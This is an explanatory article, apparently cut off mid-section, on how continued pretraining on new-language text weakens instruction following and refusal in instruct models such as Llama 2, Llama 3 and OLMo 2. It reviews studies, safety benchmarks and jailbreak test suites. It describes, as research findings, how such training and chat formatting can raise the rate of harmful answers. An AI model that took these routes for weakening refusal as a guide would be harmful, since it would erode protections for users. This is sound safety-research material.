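# How continued pretraining on new-language text erases instruction following and refusal in language models

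## What post-training adds to a model, and how its loss is measured

Continued pretraining is the further training of an existing language model on plain, unlabelled text. Developers use it, among other things, to add a language that the model handles badly. It teaches the language and costs far less than training a new model, but it also tends to damage the model's existing abilities. These include following users' instructions and refusing harmful requests, both of which developers had added late and at some expense.

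An assistant such as Llama 3.1 Instruct is trained in two stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, because web pages also contain lists of questions. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) uses the term to cover instruction tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and other kinds of fine-tuning. The resulting model is called an instruct model or, in some papers, a chat model.

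Their own post-training recipe starts from the Llama 3.1 base models and has three steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on prompts paired with good answers. If a prompt is harmful, the good answer is a refusal. The second is preference tuning, in which the model trains on pairs of answers, one better than the other. In the third, the model receives a reward only when a program can confirm that its answer is correct, for example by checking a sum or a required format.

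An instruct model receives conversations in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where each turn begins and ends. A typical template places a description of the assistant between an opening and a closing marker, then the user's question between the same pair. The text ends just after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model writes from there. In *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) suppose that these markers help to activate instruction following, because they appear whenever the model acts as an assistant and hardly anywhere else.

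Continued pretraining returns to the objective of the first stage. The language that a model already knows well, here English, is the source language, and the language that developers add is the target language. In *BLOOM+1*, Yong, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2022) applied continued pretraining to BLOOM, a multilingual base model, using text in languages that BLOOM lacked. Training on roughly 200 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the 350 billion in BLOOM's pretraining, made the base model forget some of its English at every size they tested. This is called catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data changes the weights that supported an earlier ability and the model loses that ability.

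The same paper has an early sign that instruction tuning faces the same risk. BLOOMZ is BLOOM fine-tuned on a large mixture of task prompts, a simple form of post-training. Yong and colleagues added adapters, small layers inside each block of the network, to the smallest BLOOMZ and trained them on plain German text. Median accuracy on a German inference test with three possible answers fell from about 38.5 per cent to 33, which is chance. When they instead trained such adapters in the base model and moved them to BLOOMZ, it kept its ability. So neither the German text nor the extra layers can fully explain the loss, which came from running plain-text training on the instruction-tuned model itself. The control is good, but the evidence is limited because the model had only 560 million parameters and started only about five points above chance.

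### Why developers start from an instruct model

Most languages have too little post-training data to avoid that risk by teaching the base model the language first and then post-training it in that language. Yamaguchi and colleagues count 472 manually annotated Burmese instruction samples in Aya, a multilingual dataset of prompts and answers, while the kind of adaptation they study typically needs millions of tokens. Human feedback in such languages is even more expensive to collect, and machine-translated conversations have not been consistently effective.

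A small quantity of instruction data may not help much either. When Yong and colleagues fine-tuned a 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM on Russian tasks alone, it did only slightly better than the base model, and on only one test. Adding the Russian tasks to the full multilingual mixture worked better, which they attributed to the greater variety of tasks. This approach is available for Russian but mostly unavailable for Burmese or Igbo.

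Some models also have no publicly available base version. Microsoft released Phi-3 and Phi-4 without one, for safety reasons according to the 2024 paper by Yamaguchi and colleagues, and Velvet, EXAONE-3.5 and Trillion are available only as chat models. Without a base model, developers can't follow the ordinary sequence, nor can they adapt a base model and then transfer the post-training by adding the difference in weights between the base and instruct releases.

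Only plain text remains, and even that is scarce. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) report in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates* that English makes up about 44 per cent of Common Crawl, the web archive that feeds most pretraining collections, and Igbo 0.0007 per cent. They could still gather 200 million tokens for each of their five languages. A developer who has that much raw text, no instruction data and an open instruct model will train the model on the raw text and hope that it keeps the behaviour it learned in post-training.

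### What the training loss contains

The reason they may not survive lies in the quantity that training minimises. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and a model with weights $\theta$, the next-token loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Each term is small when the model gives the actual next token a high probability. A training step computes how the loss changes with each weight, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. Training repeats this step thousands of times.

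Take the Swahili sentence *Mvua inanyesha leo*, "it is raining today", and suppose for simplicity that each word is one token. The loss has three terms:

$$L = -\log p(\text{Mvua}) - \log p(\text{inanyesha} \mid \text{Mvua}) - \log p(\text{leo} \mid \text{Mvua inanyesha}).$$

If the model gives the three words probabilities of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.1, the loss is 4.61 + 1.61 + 2.30 = 8.52. If the model learns some Swahili in training and the probabilities rise to 0.02, 0.5 and 0.25, the loss falls to 5.99.

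Two versions of this model could give exactly those three probabilities even if one declines 95 of every 100 harmful requests in English and the other complies with all of them. Their loss on the sentence would be identical, because the formula doesn't include the probability of a refusal after a harmful request or of a helpful answer after a harmless one. Nothing in the training therefore preserves either ability.

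Supervised fine-tuning uses almost the same formula on different text. With $q$ for a request inside the chat template and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the tokens of a good answer, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

When $q$ is a harmful request and $y$ is a refusal, any weakening of the refusal increases this sum, and the next training step counteracts it. The loss in continued pretraining on plain text omits all such terms. Developers can restore some of them by mixing data like that used in the earlier training into the new data, which is called replay.

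The template markers are in a slightly worse position than the rest. Both papers by Yamaguchi and colleagues remove the template during continued pretraining, because raw web text has no user and no assistant, and the 2024 paper puts it back when the model has to answer. In between, the markers never occur. But they remain in the vocabulary, and the model turns its scores $z_v$ for all tokens into probabilities by dividing by a common total:

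$$p(x_t) = \frac{e^{z_{x_t}}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}.$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to the score of any token that did not come next equals that token's probability, which is positive, so each training step lowers that score. The marker that ends an assistant's turn never comes next in a Swahili news article, so training on such articles only lowers its score, though usually by very little because its probability there is already close to zero.

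If the loss has no term for an ability, that ability is unprotected but not necessarily lost. Whether training on Swahili disturbs refusal in English depends on how much the weights that change for Swahili overlap with the weights used for refusal. It also depends on how many weights can change. Full fine-tuning can change all of them, while LoRA, a common method that needs fewer computing resources, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. The size of the damage has to be tested experimentally.

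### Tests of instruction following and chat

IFEval gives the model a request with conditions that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a word that must appear. The score is the share of prompts for which the response meets all the conditions, and it doesn't measure whether the response makes sense. The "loose" version of the check, unlike the "strict" one, ignores additions such as an introductory line. Lambert and colleagues report the loose score, while both papers by Yamaguchi and colleagues report the strict one.

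An IFEval score may not show how well a model follows other kinds of instructions. Lambert and colleagues wrote 52 constraints not among IFEval's 25 and found that Tülu 3 8B, which scored 82.4 per cent on IFEval, scored 24.3 per cent on the new set. The new constraints may be harder, but the final stage of the model's training also used IFEval-style prompts, and Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that their choices of training data overfitted to IFEval. A fall in IFEval score after continued pretraining can therefore include the loss of skills specific to IFEval's constraints as well as of general instruction following.

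AlpacaEval 2 scores whole answers to prompts that resemble those of real users. A judge model compares each response with one by GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins, usually corrected for length because judges tend to favour long answers. In MT-Bench, a judge model grades two-turn conversations. Yamaguchi and colleagues use GPT-4.1 nano as the judge for AlpacaEval and Flow-Judge, a small open model, for MT-Bench. Flow-Judge grades on a five-point scale, so a drop of half a point is large.

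GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic word problems. The model writes out its working, but only the final number is scored. Lambert and colleagues classify it as a mathematics test. Yamaguchi and colleagues group it with the chat tests and present the worked examples as earlier turns of a conversation, so a model that no longer handles the chat template well may score badly even if it can still do the arithmetic.

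All four tests score text that the model has written in English, so they measure damage to its abilities in the source language. Few comparable tests exist in the target languages, and Yamaguchi and colleagues cite evidence that judge models give unstable verdicts in low-resource languages such as Amharic. Losses are reported either in points or as a percentage of the starting score, and the two are easy to confuse. A fall from 80 to 60, for example, is a loss of 20 points or 25 per cent.

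### Tests of refusal

In their 2025 paper, Yamaguchi and colleagues measure refusal by the unweighted average score on the six tests in the Tülu 3 safety suite. In each test, the model responds to prompts and a classifier labels the responses. The table shows what each test contains and the scores Lambert and colleagues report for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and for their own 8B model at two stages, after supervised fine-tuning and after the full recipe.

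| Test | Prompts | Penalises refusing harmless requests? | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | Tülu 3 8B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 321 harmful, some about copyrighted text | No | 82.8 | 98.4 | 94.7 |
| XSTest | 200 harmful, 250 harmless but similar in wording | Yes | 92.7 | 90.4 | 93.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 1,725 items, 45 per cent of them adversarial | No | 86.2 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
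| JailbreakTrigger | 400, using 13 methods of attack | No | 78.8 | 95.8 | 85.5 |
| Do-Anything-Now | 300 harmful requests inside jailbreak templates | No | 45.0 | 88.3 | 62.0 |
| WildJailbreakTest | 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless, all adversarial | Yes | 65.6 | 86.7 | 78.8 |
| Average | | | 75.2 | 93.1 | 85.5 |

A jailbreak is a prompt that wraps a harmful request in a story, a role or another device to get past the model's training. The harmful requests in Do-Anything-Now come from HarmBench, so the gap between the two tests in the Llama column is almost entirely due to the wrapping.

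The suite penalises a model only lightly for refusing harmless requests. A model that refused everything would score 100 on four of the tests and 44 on XSTest. On WildJailbreakTest it would score 50 if the harmful and harmless sets are weighted equally, or 90 if all prompts are pooled. Its average would be between 82 and 89, about the same as the finished Tülu 3 8B. A model that refused nothing would average between 11 and 18. A clear fall in the average therefore almost always means that the model has stopped refusing requests it used to refuse. A steady average is weaker evidence that the model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

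The last two columns show that instruction following and refusal do not always move together. Between supervised fine-tuning and the final model, IFEval rose from 72.8 to 82.4 while the safety average fell from 93.1 to 85.5, with the steepest fall on Do-Anything-Now. If the two can move in opposite directions during post-training, which uses assistant data throughout, there is little reason to assume they decline together when a model trains on plain text.

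*WildGuard* (2024) introduced the classifier behind these scores, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that takes a prompt and a response and separately classifies whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. Lambert and colleagues score by refusal. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later family of open models, uses several of the same tests but scores them by whether the output is safe. Under that rule, an incoherent answer can count as safe even though the model did not refuse. So can an answer in the wrong language, which Yamaguchi and colleagues saw some adapted models give to English instructions.

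### Tests that score given sentences

A third group of tests is often labeled as safety tests but does not measure refusal. TruthfulQA consists of questions that people tend to get wrong because of common misconceptions. The multiple-choice version that Lambert and colleagues use scores the model on the probabilities it assigns to the true and false options it is given, so the model does not write an answer. ToxiGen and ImplicitHate supply benign and hateful sentences, and the score is the percentage of cases in which the model assigns the benign one a higher probability.

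Yamaguchi and colleagues used these three as safety tests in 2024, translated into the target languages. In 2025 they used the Tülu 3 suite, in English. The two sets of results are not interchangeable. Better modelling of Telugu could by itself change which of two Telugu sentences a model assigns a higher probability, without changing which requests it carries out. A model may also assign a low probability to a slur and still write a burglary plan when a user politely requests one.

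## Llama chat models trained on Traditional Chinese, with and without chat formatting

Li and Lee of National Taiwan University reported one of the early controlled experiments on this loss in *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models* (January 2024). They took Llama-2-7b-chat, Meta's 7-billion-parameter instruct model from 2023, and continued its pretraining on 1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese from websites and news pages, with no weights frozen. They held the learning rate at 3e-5, and each step covered about 4 million tokens, so one pass over the text took only about 250 steps.

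The experiment used Llama 2, which is several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to what a current model would lose. The pattern is still useful, because some abilities changed a great deal and others hardly at all.

### What changed in the Llama 2 model

The training text contained no chat markers. Li and Lee added them only at test time, around each prompt. To examine the form of the answers, they used 2,000 sentences from TED talks as prompts, each in an English and a Chinese version. One program identified the language of each answer. Another measured repetition, the share of four-token sequences that duplicate an earlier one:

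$$\text{rep-}4 = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different four-token sequences}}{\text{number of all four-token sequences}}.$$

A text with 100 such sequences, only 45 of them different, scores 0.55.

The toxicity test used statements about minority groups from ToxiGen as prompts, and the model wrote a response to each. This differs from the version of ToxiGen that compares the probabilities of given sentences. Google Translate translated Chinese responses into English, and a classifier identified the toxic responses. The scores appear to be percentages.

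| Measure | Llama 2 7B, base | Llama 2 7B Chat | Chat model after the Chinese text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese answers to Chinese prompts, % | 79.45 | 0.95 | 83.50 |
| Repetition, Chinese prompts | 0.796 | 0.103 | 0.552 |
| Repetition, English prompts | 0.843 | 0.080 | 0.137 |
| Toxicity, Chinese prompts | 24.80 | 0.22 | 5.74 |
| Toxicity, English prompts | 20.30 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| TruthfulQA, Chinese | 45.9 | 49.7 | 48.5 |
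| TruthfulQA, English | 39.0 | 44.6 | 40.2 |
| MMLU (57 subjects, in English) | 46.5 | 46.6 | 49.1 |
| C-eval-tw (exam questions in Chinese) | 32.2 | 32.9 | 33.4 |

Before the training, the chat model answered almost every Chinese prompt in English. Afterwards it answered most of them in Chinese, and it still answered English prompts in English. But many of the Chinese answers were repetitive. When Li and Lee asked about Mexico City, the model began with a reasonable description and then kept repeating a clause about the city's long history and rich cultural resources. Even repetition of 20-token sequences rose from 0.008 to 0.422, so the model was looping over whole sentences. It had not learned this from the training corpus, where repetition of four-token sequences was only 0.141.

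Scores on knowledge tests barely changed. MMLU rose by 2.5 points and C-eval-tw by half a point, while ARC and HellaSwag, two English tests of science and common sense, fell by 1.6 and 1.0. Li and Lee write that almost all the further-trained models beat the original on ARC and HellaSwag, but their table shows the reverse. They conclude that continued pretraining preserves knowledge but reduces reliability.

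Part of this contrast arises because post-training had barely changed the MMLU score, which was 46.5 for the base model and 46.6 for the chat model. Training on Chinese text therefore had almost no gain to erase. The base and chat models do differ on repetition, toxicity and truthfulness, and on all three the further-trained model moved back towards the base model. On English TruthfulQA, it lost 4.4 points of the chat model's 5.6-point lead over the base model. The knowledge tests are also multiple choice, so a model that repeats itself whenever it writes can still answer them correctly.

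Newer models show a similar split between knowledge and behaviour. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale (2025)* finds low to moderate forgetting of knowledge after continued pretraining on specialised domains. *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning (2024)* reports that Llama 3 8B Instruct lost up to 10 points on an instruction-following test after training on 1 billion new tokens. Li and Lee did not test instruction following. Their TED prompts are ordinary sentences, mostly without a request, so the answers show whether the model writes coherently in the right language.

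The toxicity scores are harder to interpret. They rose sharply on Chinese prompts and hardly at all on English ones, but the original chat model rarely wrote anything except English, so its score of 0.22 on Chinese prompts came almost entirely from English answers. Some of the increase may therefore reflect a weakness in Chinese that the model always had, which appeared only when it began to write Chinese, rather than good behaviour that the Chinese training text erased. Li and Lee could have checked this by telling the original model to answer in Chinese and scoring those answers, but they don't report doing so.

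They also did not send the model harmful requests to test whether it would refuse, although their ethics statement warns that continued pretraining can compromise safety alignment. A model can respond politely to a hateful statement without refusing anything.

*Chat Vector* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained Llama 2 13B Chat on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, fine-tuned it on about 80,000 Chinese prompts and answers, and then tested it on 200 Chinese prompts in each of seven risk categories. In the category of crimes and illegal activities, a GPT-3.5 judge rated 14.5 per cent of its answers unsafe, compared with 37.5 per cent for a base model given the same Chinese training and fine-tuning. Much of the chat model's original safety training therefore appears to have survived.

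Some of it had probably been lost, though. When Huang and colleagues added the difference between the original chat and base weights to that adapted base model, the rate was 2.5 per cent. They did not include the original chat model in the comparison, so the size of the loss is unknown, and the Chinese fine-tuning may have caused some of it.

### Freezing, LoRA and (IA)³

Li and Lee then repeated the training in ten restricted versions. In some they froze the first or last ten layers, keeping those weights fixed. In others they froze or trained only one kind of module, either attention, which carries information between tokens, or the feed-forward network, which processes each token separately.

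Li and Lee trained the remaining versions with LoRA or (IA)³, each at the original learning rate and at one ten times higher. Both methods leave the original weights unchanged. LoRA added about 4.2 million parameters across two parts of each attention module. (IA)³ added about 0.6 million, which are only multipliers for some of the model's internal activations. The table lists the versions from fewest Chinese answers to most, and its last three columns are all for Chinese prompts.

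| Version | Parameters trained, % | Chinese answers, % | Repetition | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (IA)³, 3e-5 | 0.009 | 1.10 | 0.109 | 0.17 |
| (IA)³, 3e-4 | 0.009 | 4.05 | 0.143 | 0.11 |
| LoRA, 3e-5 | 0.06 | 28.85 | 0.244 | 0.79 |
| Attention frozen | 68 | 58.50 | 0.401 | 3.15 |
| Only feed-forward trained | 64 | 58.60 | 0.409 | 3.39 |
| Only attention trained | 32 | 61.95 | 0.441 | 3.27 |
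| Feed-forward frozen | 36 | 63.80 | 0.443 | 3.31 |
| Last ten layers frozen | 70 | 76.25 | 0.524 | 4.69 |
| All weights trained | 100 | 83.50 | 0.552 | 5.74 |
| First ten layers frozen | 70 | 89.20 | 0.599 | 7.12 |
| LoRA, 3e-4 | 0.06 | 90.85 | 0.621 | 7.97 |

Repetition rises with every row and toxicity with nearly every row. No version shifted substantially to Chinese while keeping the original model's behaviour. (IA)³ preserved almost all of that behaviour but kept answering in English.

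A short calculation suggests what the remedies were doing. Suppose that the answers in English kept the original repetition score of 0.103. If a share $s$ of the answers is in Chinese and the overall score is $R$, the repetition $r$ within the Chinese answers follows from

$$R = s\,r + (1-s) \times 0.103.$$

Full training gives $r = 0.64$. The milder LoRA run gives 0.59 and the stronger one 0.67. The other six versions with a substantial share of Chinese answers fall between these values. The remedies therefore changed how often the model answered in Chinese much more than how well it wrote when it did.

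Answer language doesn't explain toxicity in the same way. By the same calculation, about 2 per cent of Chinese answers were toxic for the milder LoRA run, 7 per cent for full training and 9 per cent for the stronger LoRA run, so the Chinese answers themselves became more toxic as training had more effect. These estimates are rough because the language shares come from the TED sentences and the toxicity scores from other prompts.

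The two LoRA runs also show that the number of trainable parameters is a poor guide to the damage. Both trained the same 0.06 per cent of parameters, but LoRA was among the least harmful versions at the low learning rate, and at the high one it did more harm than training every weight at 3e-5. Developers therefore can't assume that using LoRA will keep the model's behaviour safe.

The position of the frozen weights also seems to matter. Freezing the first ten layers leaves as many weights trainable as freezing the last ten, but one result is higher than with full training and the other is lower. Each version was run only once, so this is weak evidence. Later work on OLMo 2 examines partial freezing in more detail.

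### Putting a chat template around the text

All these remedies restricted the weights without changing the training text. *InstructionCP* (Chen, Hwang and Lee, 2025) introduced Instruction Continual Pre-training (InsCP), which wraps the text in a chat template. Chen, Hwang and Lee suspected that the model forgets how to hold a conversation because plain text looks nothing like the conversations in its post-training, and that the template would prevent this. An earlier preprint (Chen and Lee, 2024) gives more detail on the choice of data.

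The model was Llama 3 8B Instruct. For each piece of Chinese text, they built a training sequence in this order:

1. the marker that opens a conversation;
2. a user's turn with nothing in it;
3. the marker that opens the assistant's turn;
4. the Chinese text;
5. the marker that ends the turn.

Ordinary next-token training followed. With $c$ for everything that comes before the text $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and $e$ for the final marker, the part of the loss that matters here is

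$$L_{\text{InsCP}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}) - \log p_\theta(e \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_n).$$

This is the supervised fine-tuning loss with an empty user request. Unlike the loss on plain text, it includes a term for the probability of ending the turn when the answer is complete, and training raises that probability at the end of every text. But because the request is always empty, the loss still has no term for following or refusing an instruction.

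Chen and colleagues trained on 0.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese instruction data, which consists of questions paired with answers. They split each pair into two separate texts, so the model learned to write some questions in the assistant's turn.

They selected the data by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. For tokens $d_1, \dots, d_M$ it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log p(d_i)\right),$$

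or the exponential of the average next-token loss. A perplexity of 15 means that the model gives the actual next token a probability of one in fifteen, on a geometric average. Chen and Lee tried Wikipedia text with a perplexity of 30 or more and two kinds of instruction data with a perplexity of 15 or less. They report that all the low-perplexity instruction data worked. They give no scores for the Wikipedia text, though they go on to list the need for low-perplexity instruction data as a limitation of the method.

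Their explanation is that low-perplexity text resembles what the model would have written anyway, so training on it disturbs the model's existing abilities very little. Using such text is also part of their case for a small dataset, because it is hard to find in quantity, particularly for languages with few resources. Training on 0.1 billion tokens was enough to make the model answer in Chinese, though they did not compare different amounts.

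The figure of 0.1 billion tokens counts the data only once. Training ran for ten epochs, or passes over the data, so the model processed about 1 billion tokens, as many as Li and Lee's whole corpus contained. Llama 3 also knew a good deal of Chinese already. Its score on C-eval-tw was 47.3 before the training and 48.9 after, and its score on TMMLU+, another exam in Traditional Chinese, fell from 43.0 to 41.9. The model mainly learned which language to answer in. A developer who wants to add Igbo or Burmese has to teach much more than that, and those languages lack the instruction data that InsCP uses.

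### Results with and without the template

Chen and colleagues trained a second copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct without the chat template. According to the published version of the paper, the data were identical. They trained both copies for ten epochs at a learning rate of 3e-5. GPT-4 scored the MT-Bench answers on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Measure | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Trained without template | Trained with template (InsCP) |
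|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese answers to Chinese prompts, % | 9 | 49 | 99 |
| MT-Bench, English | 7.8 | 4.3 | 7.6 |
| MT-Bench, Chinese | 4.1 | 4.6 | 6.7 |
| MT-Bench, Japanese | 4.9 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| TruthfulQA, English | 51.6 | 50.8 | 51.8 |
| TruthfulQA, Chinese | 52.7 | 50.5 | 53.8 |
| Toxicity, English | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Toxicity, Chinese | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| MMLU | 67.2 | 66.1 | 65.6 |

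The Japanese row comes from separate models, which Chen and colleagues trained on 70 million tokens of Japanese instruction data. They report no safety tests for these models.

The clearest result is on English MT-Bench, where the score fell by 3.5 points without the chat template and by 0.2 with it. The Chinese and Japanese scores are less informative about answer quality because the judge was instructed to give zero to any answer in the wrong language. The original model's score of 4.1 in Chinese reflects its tendency to reply in English, so part of the improvement under InsCP comes from replying in the right language.

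Chen and colleagues report that without the template, the model's answers often contained text unrelated to the prompt, and the model seemed to have forgotten how to end a conversation. We would expect this if training had made the end-of-turn marker less likely. The drop on MT-Bench may therefore overstate the loss of instruction following, since a judge will mark down a good answer that runs on into unrelated text. Scoring each answer only up to the point where it should have stopped would separate failure to stop from failure to follow instructions.

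The safety results support much weaker conclusions. Chen and colleagues write that the model trained with the template keeps its ability to defend against toxic inputs, but they base this on tests of toxicity, truthfulness and sentiment, and did not test refusal. If their toxicity scores are percentages, as Li and Lee's are, every toxicity score in those two rows is below a third of one per cent, and the difference between 0.26 and 0.16 is one answer in a thousand.

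The BOLD sentiment test adds no useful evidence, because researchers disagree about whether a higher score is better or worse. On Chinese prompts, the score rose from 0.55 to 0.68 without the template. Chen and colleagues count this rise as harm, but Li and Lee had counted a fall on the same test as the bad result.

### Whether missing formatting causes the loss

The template caused the gap between the two copies of Llama 3, at least on English MT-Bench and in this one pair of runs. The data's small size and careful selection can't explain the gap, because both copies were trained on the same data. The experiment doesn't show whether the effect came from the marker that ends the turn, the markers that open it, or simply the separation of each text from the next.

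The comparison also leaves out the text that most developers would use. The instruction data were already close to the model's own output, and Chen and Lee's remarks on Wikipedia suggest that the template may not be enough with other text. Even that is uncertain, because the Wikipedia text differed from the instruction data in kind as well as in perplexity. A complete experiment would train on ordinary web text with and without the template and compare the results with those for the selected data. Missing formatting has been shown to reduce chat ability only on one small, favourable dataset, and how much it contributes to the damage from a billion tokens of news is unknown.

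Other experiments also suggest that formatting matters, though not in every case. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained recent open models on invented facts in English. Training without a chat template strongly degraded instruction following, so they formatted every training sentence as a user message, whereas Chen and colleagues had put their training text in the assistant's turn.

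Zhang, Mai and Flek (2025), in *IKnow*, compared plain next-token training on English documents with tasks in dialogue format, such as filling in a missing word. When all the weights of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct were trained on the plain text of 3,000 news articles, its score on questions about those articles fell from 34.7 to 0.2. After the missing-word task, it scored 35.5. This seems to support the hypothesis, but other results don't. Qwen3 1.7B lost nothing from the same plain-text training. With LoRA, Llama's score rose to 37.2 after plain-text training and fell to 28.1 after the missing-word task. Training without chat formatting can evidently destroy a model's ability to answer questions, but often it doesn't. The dialogue versions changed the task as well as the format, and Zhang and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

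None of this evidence concerns refusal, and formatting may have the opposite effect there. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, the model Li and Lee used, on school arithmetic problems under several templates. They then sent it 400 direct harmful requests inside the chat markers. A GPT-4 judge gave the worst harmfulness rating to 2.75 per cent of the original model's answers, compared with 7.8 per cent after arithmetic training without chat markers and 11.0 per cent after the same training with them. These are averages over three runs that varied by less than one point. Arithmetic improved by nearly the same amount with either format.

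In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the model generally became less safe when the format at test time matched the format in training. The effect was even larger when the format included a safety prompt, a standing instruction to be helpful but safe. With that prompt in both training and testing, the rate of harmful answers rose from 0 to 18 per cent. When they trained with the chat markers alone and added the safety prompt only at test time, the rate was about 1 per cent.

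Lyu and colleagues' result is a reason not to infer from a good MT-Bench score that refusal has survived, although they trained on arithmetic problems with answers rather than plain Chinese text and used a learning rate three times as high as Chen and colleagues did. InsCP trains the model to produce ordinary text directly after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where a refusal would begin. The empty user's turn may limit the damage to refusal, because the model is never trained to answer an actual request. Testing the model with direct harmful requests in English and Chinese would have shown whether it does.

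## OLMo 2 with part of its weights frozen: where the loss arises

Li and Lee froze whole layers or modules of Llama 2, which mainly changed how often the model answered in Chinese. Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025) chose the weights to freeze more finely, using English data to find the ones an instruct model relies on. Their method, Source-Shielded Updates (SSU), preserved most of the model's instruction following and nearly all of its refusal, and the model still learned the new language. They also tried many other ways of choosing the frozen weights, and the results give some evidence about where the loss comes from.

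Yamaguchi and colleagues mainly used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 Instruct, whose training data is public. They trained a separate copy of each model for each of five languages, using 200 million tokens of Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa or Igbo. Full fine-tuning lowered the models' scores on chat and instruction following by about a third and their safety score by 6 to 10 per cent.

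### How Source-Shielded Updates works

SSU acts during training, unlike merging the adapted model with the original afterwards. It starts with 500 English samples from OLMo 2's own instruction-tuning data. The model reads them, and the method records how strongly each input to each weight matrix responds. It then scores every weight as its size times the norm of its input:

$$s_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2, \qquad S_j = \sum_i s_{ij}.$$

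Here $W_{ij}$ connects input $j$ to output $i$, and $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of squares of input $j$'s values over the samples. The score comes from Wanda, a method for deciding which weights to delete from a network. $S_j$ is the total score for column $j$, which contains all the weights attached to input $j$. In each matrix, SSU freezes the half of the columns with the highest totals and trains the rest on plain target-language text. The scoring takes about 95 seconds for the 7B model.

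Suppose a layer has four inputs and two outputs:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -2 & 0.1 & 1 \\ -0.5 & 1 & 0.3 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the input norms are 6, 1, 2 and 3, the column totals are 6, 3, 0.8 and 9, so SSU freezes the first and fourth columns. The first column has small weights but the largest input norm. If SSU ranked columns by weight size alone, the totals would be 1, 3, 0.4 and 3, and it would freeze the second and fourth columns.

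For the input $x = (2, 1, 1, 1)$, the outputs are 0.1 and 2.3. If training changes the second column to $(-1.5, 0.8)$ and the third to $(0.4, -0.2)$, the outputs become 0.9 and 1.6. Both outputs change even though half of the columns stay fixed.

This contradicts the paper's claim that freezing a column leaves the corresponding output dimension unchanged. Freezing a row would have that effect, but by the paper's definition a column corresponds to an input feature, so freezing it fixes only what a given value of that input contributes to each output. In the example, the first and fourth inputs together contribute $(2, 1)$ both before and after training. In a deep network, these contributions can still change, because the input values shift as earlier layers train.

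A different explanation fits the algebra. For a fixed input, the change in an output is

$$\Delta y_i = \sum_{j\ \text{trainable}} \Delta W_{ij}\, x_j.$$

SSU tends to leave weights trainable when their inputs are weak on English instructions. When an input $x_j$ is small, even a large change to its weights hardly alters the output. Igbo text may activate those inputs more strongly, which would let the model learn from them, but the paper does not measure this.

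### Results at two sizes

Yamaguchi and colleagues compared SSU with three existing methods. AdaLoRA is a version of LoRA that redistributes its small number of added parameters during training. *HFT* (2024) trains half of the parameters and freezes the other half. Gradient-Mask Tuning (GMT), from *Enhancing Large Language Model Performance with Gradient-Based Parameter Selection* (2024), averages the gradients over several batches of the new data and updates only the weights where they are largest. In these runs, HFT chose whole matrices at random, and GMT updated half of the weights.

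The table gives the average percentage change from the original model across the five languages. The last column is a score for translation from English into the new language, based on overlap with a reference translation. The original 13B model scored 22.4.

| Method | Chat and instructions, 7B | Chat and instructions, 13B | Safety, 7B | Safety, 13B | Translation score, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
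| Full fine-tuning | −34.1 | −32.3 | −6.4 | −10.2 | 33.6 |
| GMT | −27.7 | −26.3 | −6.6 | −8.0 | 33.5 |
| HFT | −18.0 | −15.1 | −3.0 | −4.4 | 33.7 |
| AdaLoRA | −9.0 | −6.1 | −3.2 | −2.7 | 23.0 |
| SSU | −5.9 | −4.7 | −0.1 | −2.0 | 34.1 |

SSU lost the least on both kinds of test. It also beat full fine-tuning on all four target-language tests at 7B and on two of them at 13B, though the differences were small. The models could therefore learn the language without as much damage as full fine-tuning caused.

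The protection was incomplete, as the 7B model still lost 17 per cent of its AlpacaEval score. Its near-perfect safety average doesn't rule out more refusals of harmless requests, because such refusals lower the average only slightly.

Full fine-tuning did less damage to the newer OLMo 3 7B, which was tested only on Igbo. It lowered the IFEval score from 79.7 to 71.7 and the safety score from 78.6 to 77.8, while SSU left them at 79.9 and 78.1. But the GSM8K score fell by 9 per cent even with SSU.

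### Which weights matter

The most informative comparisons use the 7B model and Igbo. Every version that freezes weights in this table freezes half of them.

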